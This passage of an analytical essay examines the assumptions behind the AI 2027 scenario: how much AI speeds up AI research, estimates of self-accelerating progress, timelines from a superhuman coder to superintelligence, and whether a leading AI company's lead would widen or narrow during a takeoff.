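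The assumptions that contribute most to the lead have weaker support than the financial ones. *AI 2027* assumes that AI will multiply the speed of AI research by 1.9 by the end of 2026. According to AI Futures Project, the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI had doubled their coding speed. AI Futures Project thinks this implies much less than a doubling for AI research as a whole. The estimates date from early 2026 or before, so the speedup is probably higher now.

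In a newer test, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate on its own if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, but it has been rising, so progress could start to accelerate in the near future. Over a year in which the index gained 15 points, 9 percent per point would make research 3.6 times as productive, and 15 percent would make it eight times as productive. The estimate leaves out feedback loops through revenue, which they expect to be slower.

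Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80 percent interval for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Lifland's median for the step from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is now two years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. The same starting lag matters less in a slower takeoff. If the milestones were spread over two years in the same proportions, a follower six months behind would be two milestones behind at the end instead of three. Over ten years, it would be only one behind.

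Lifland also accepts that the race is closer than in the scenario. He told AXRP that the team noticed the gap narrowing before publication but kept a single leader because changing that would have affected the whole story. He thinks the team could have predicted a close race if it had foreseen that compute wouldn't be very concentrated. A close race would also make companies less likely to keep their best models internal for months, which weakens the assumption about research compute.

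But he suspects that a small lead could still grow late in a takeoff, when a two-month lead might mean much more capable AI. A company with better AI would get more value from each chip and might be able to buy chips from companies with worse AI. Those purchases would widen the lead that the multiplier had created, and even a company with modest sales could find investors willing to pay for the chips.
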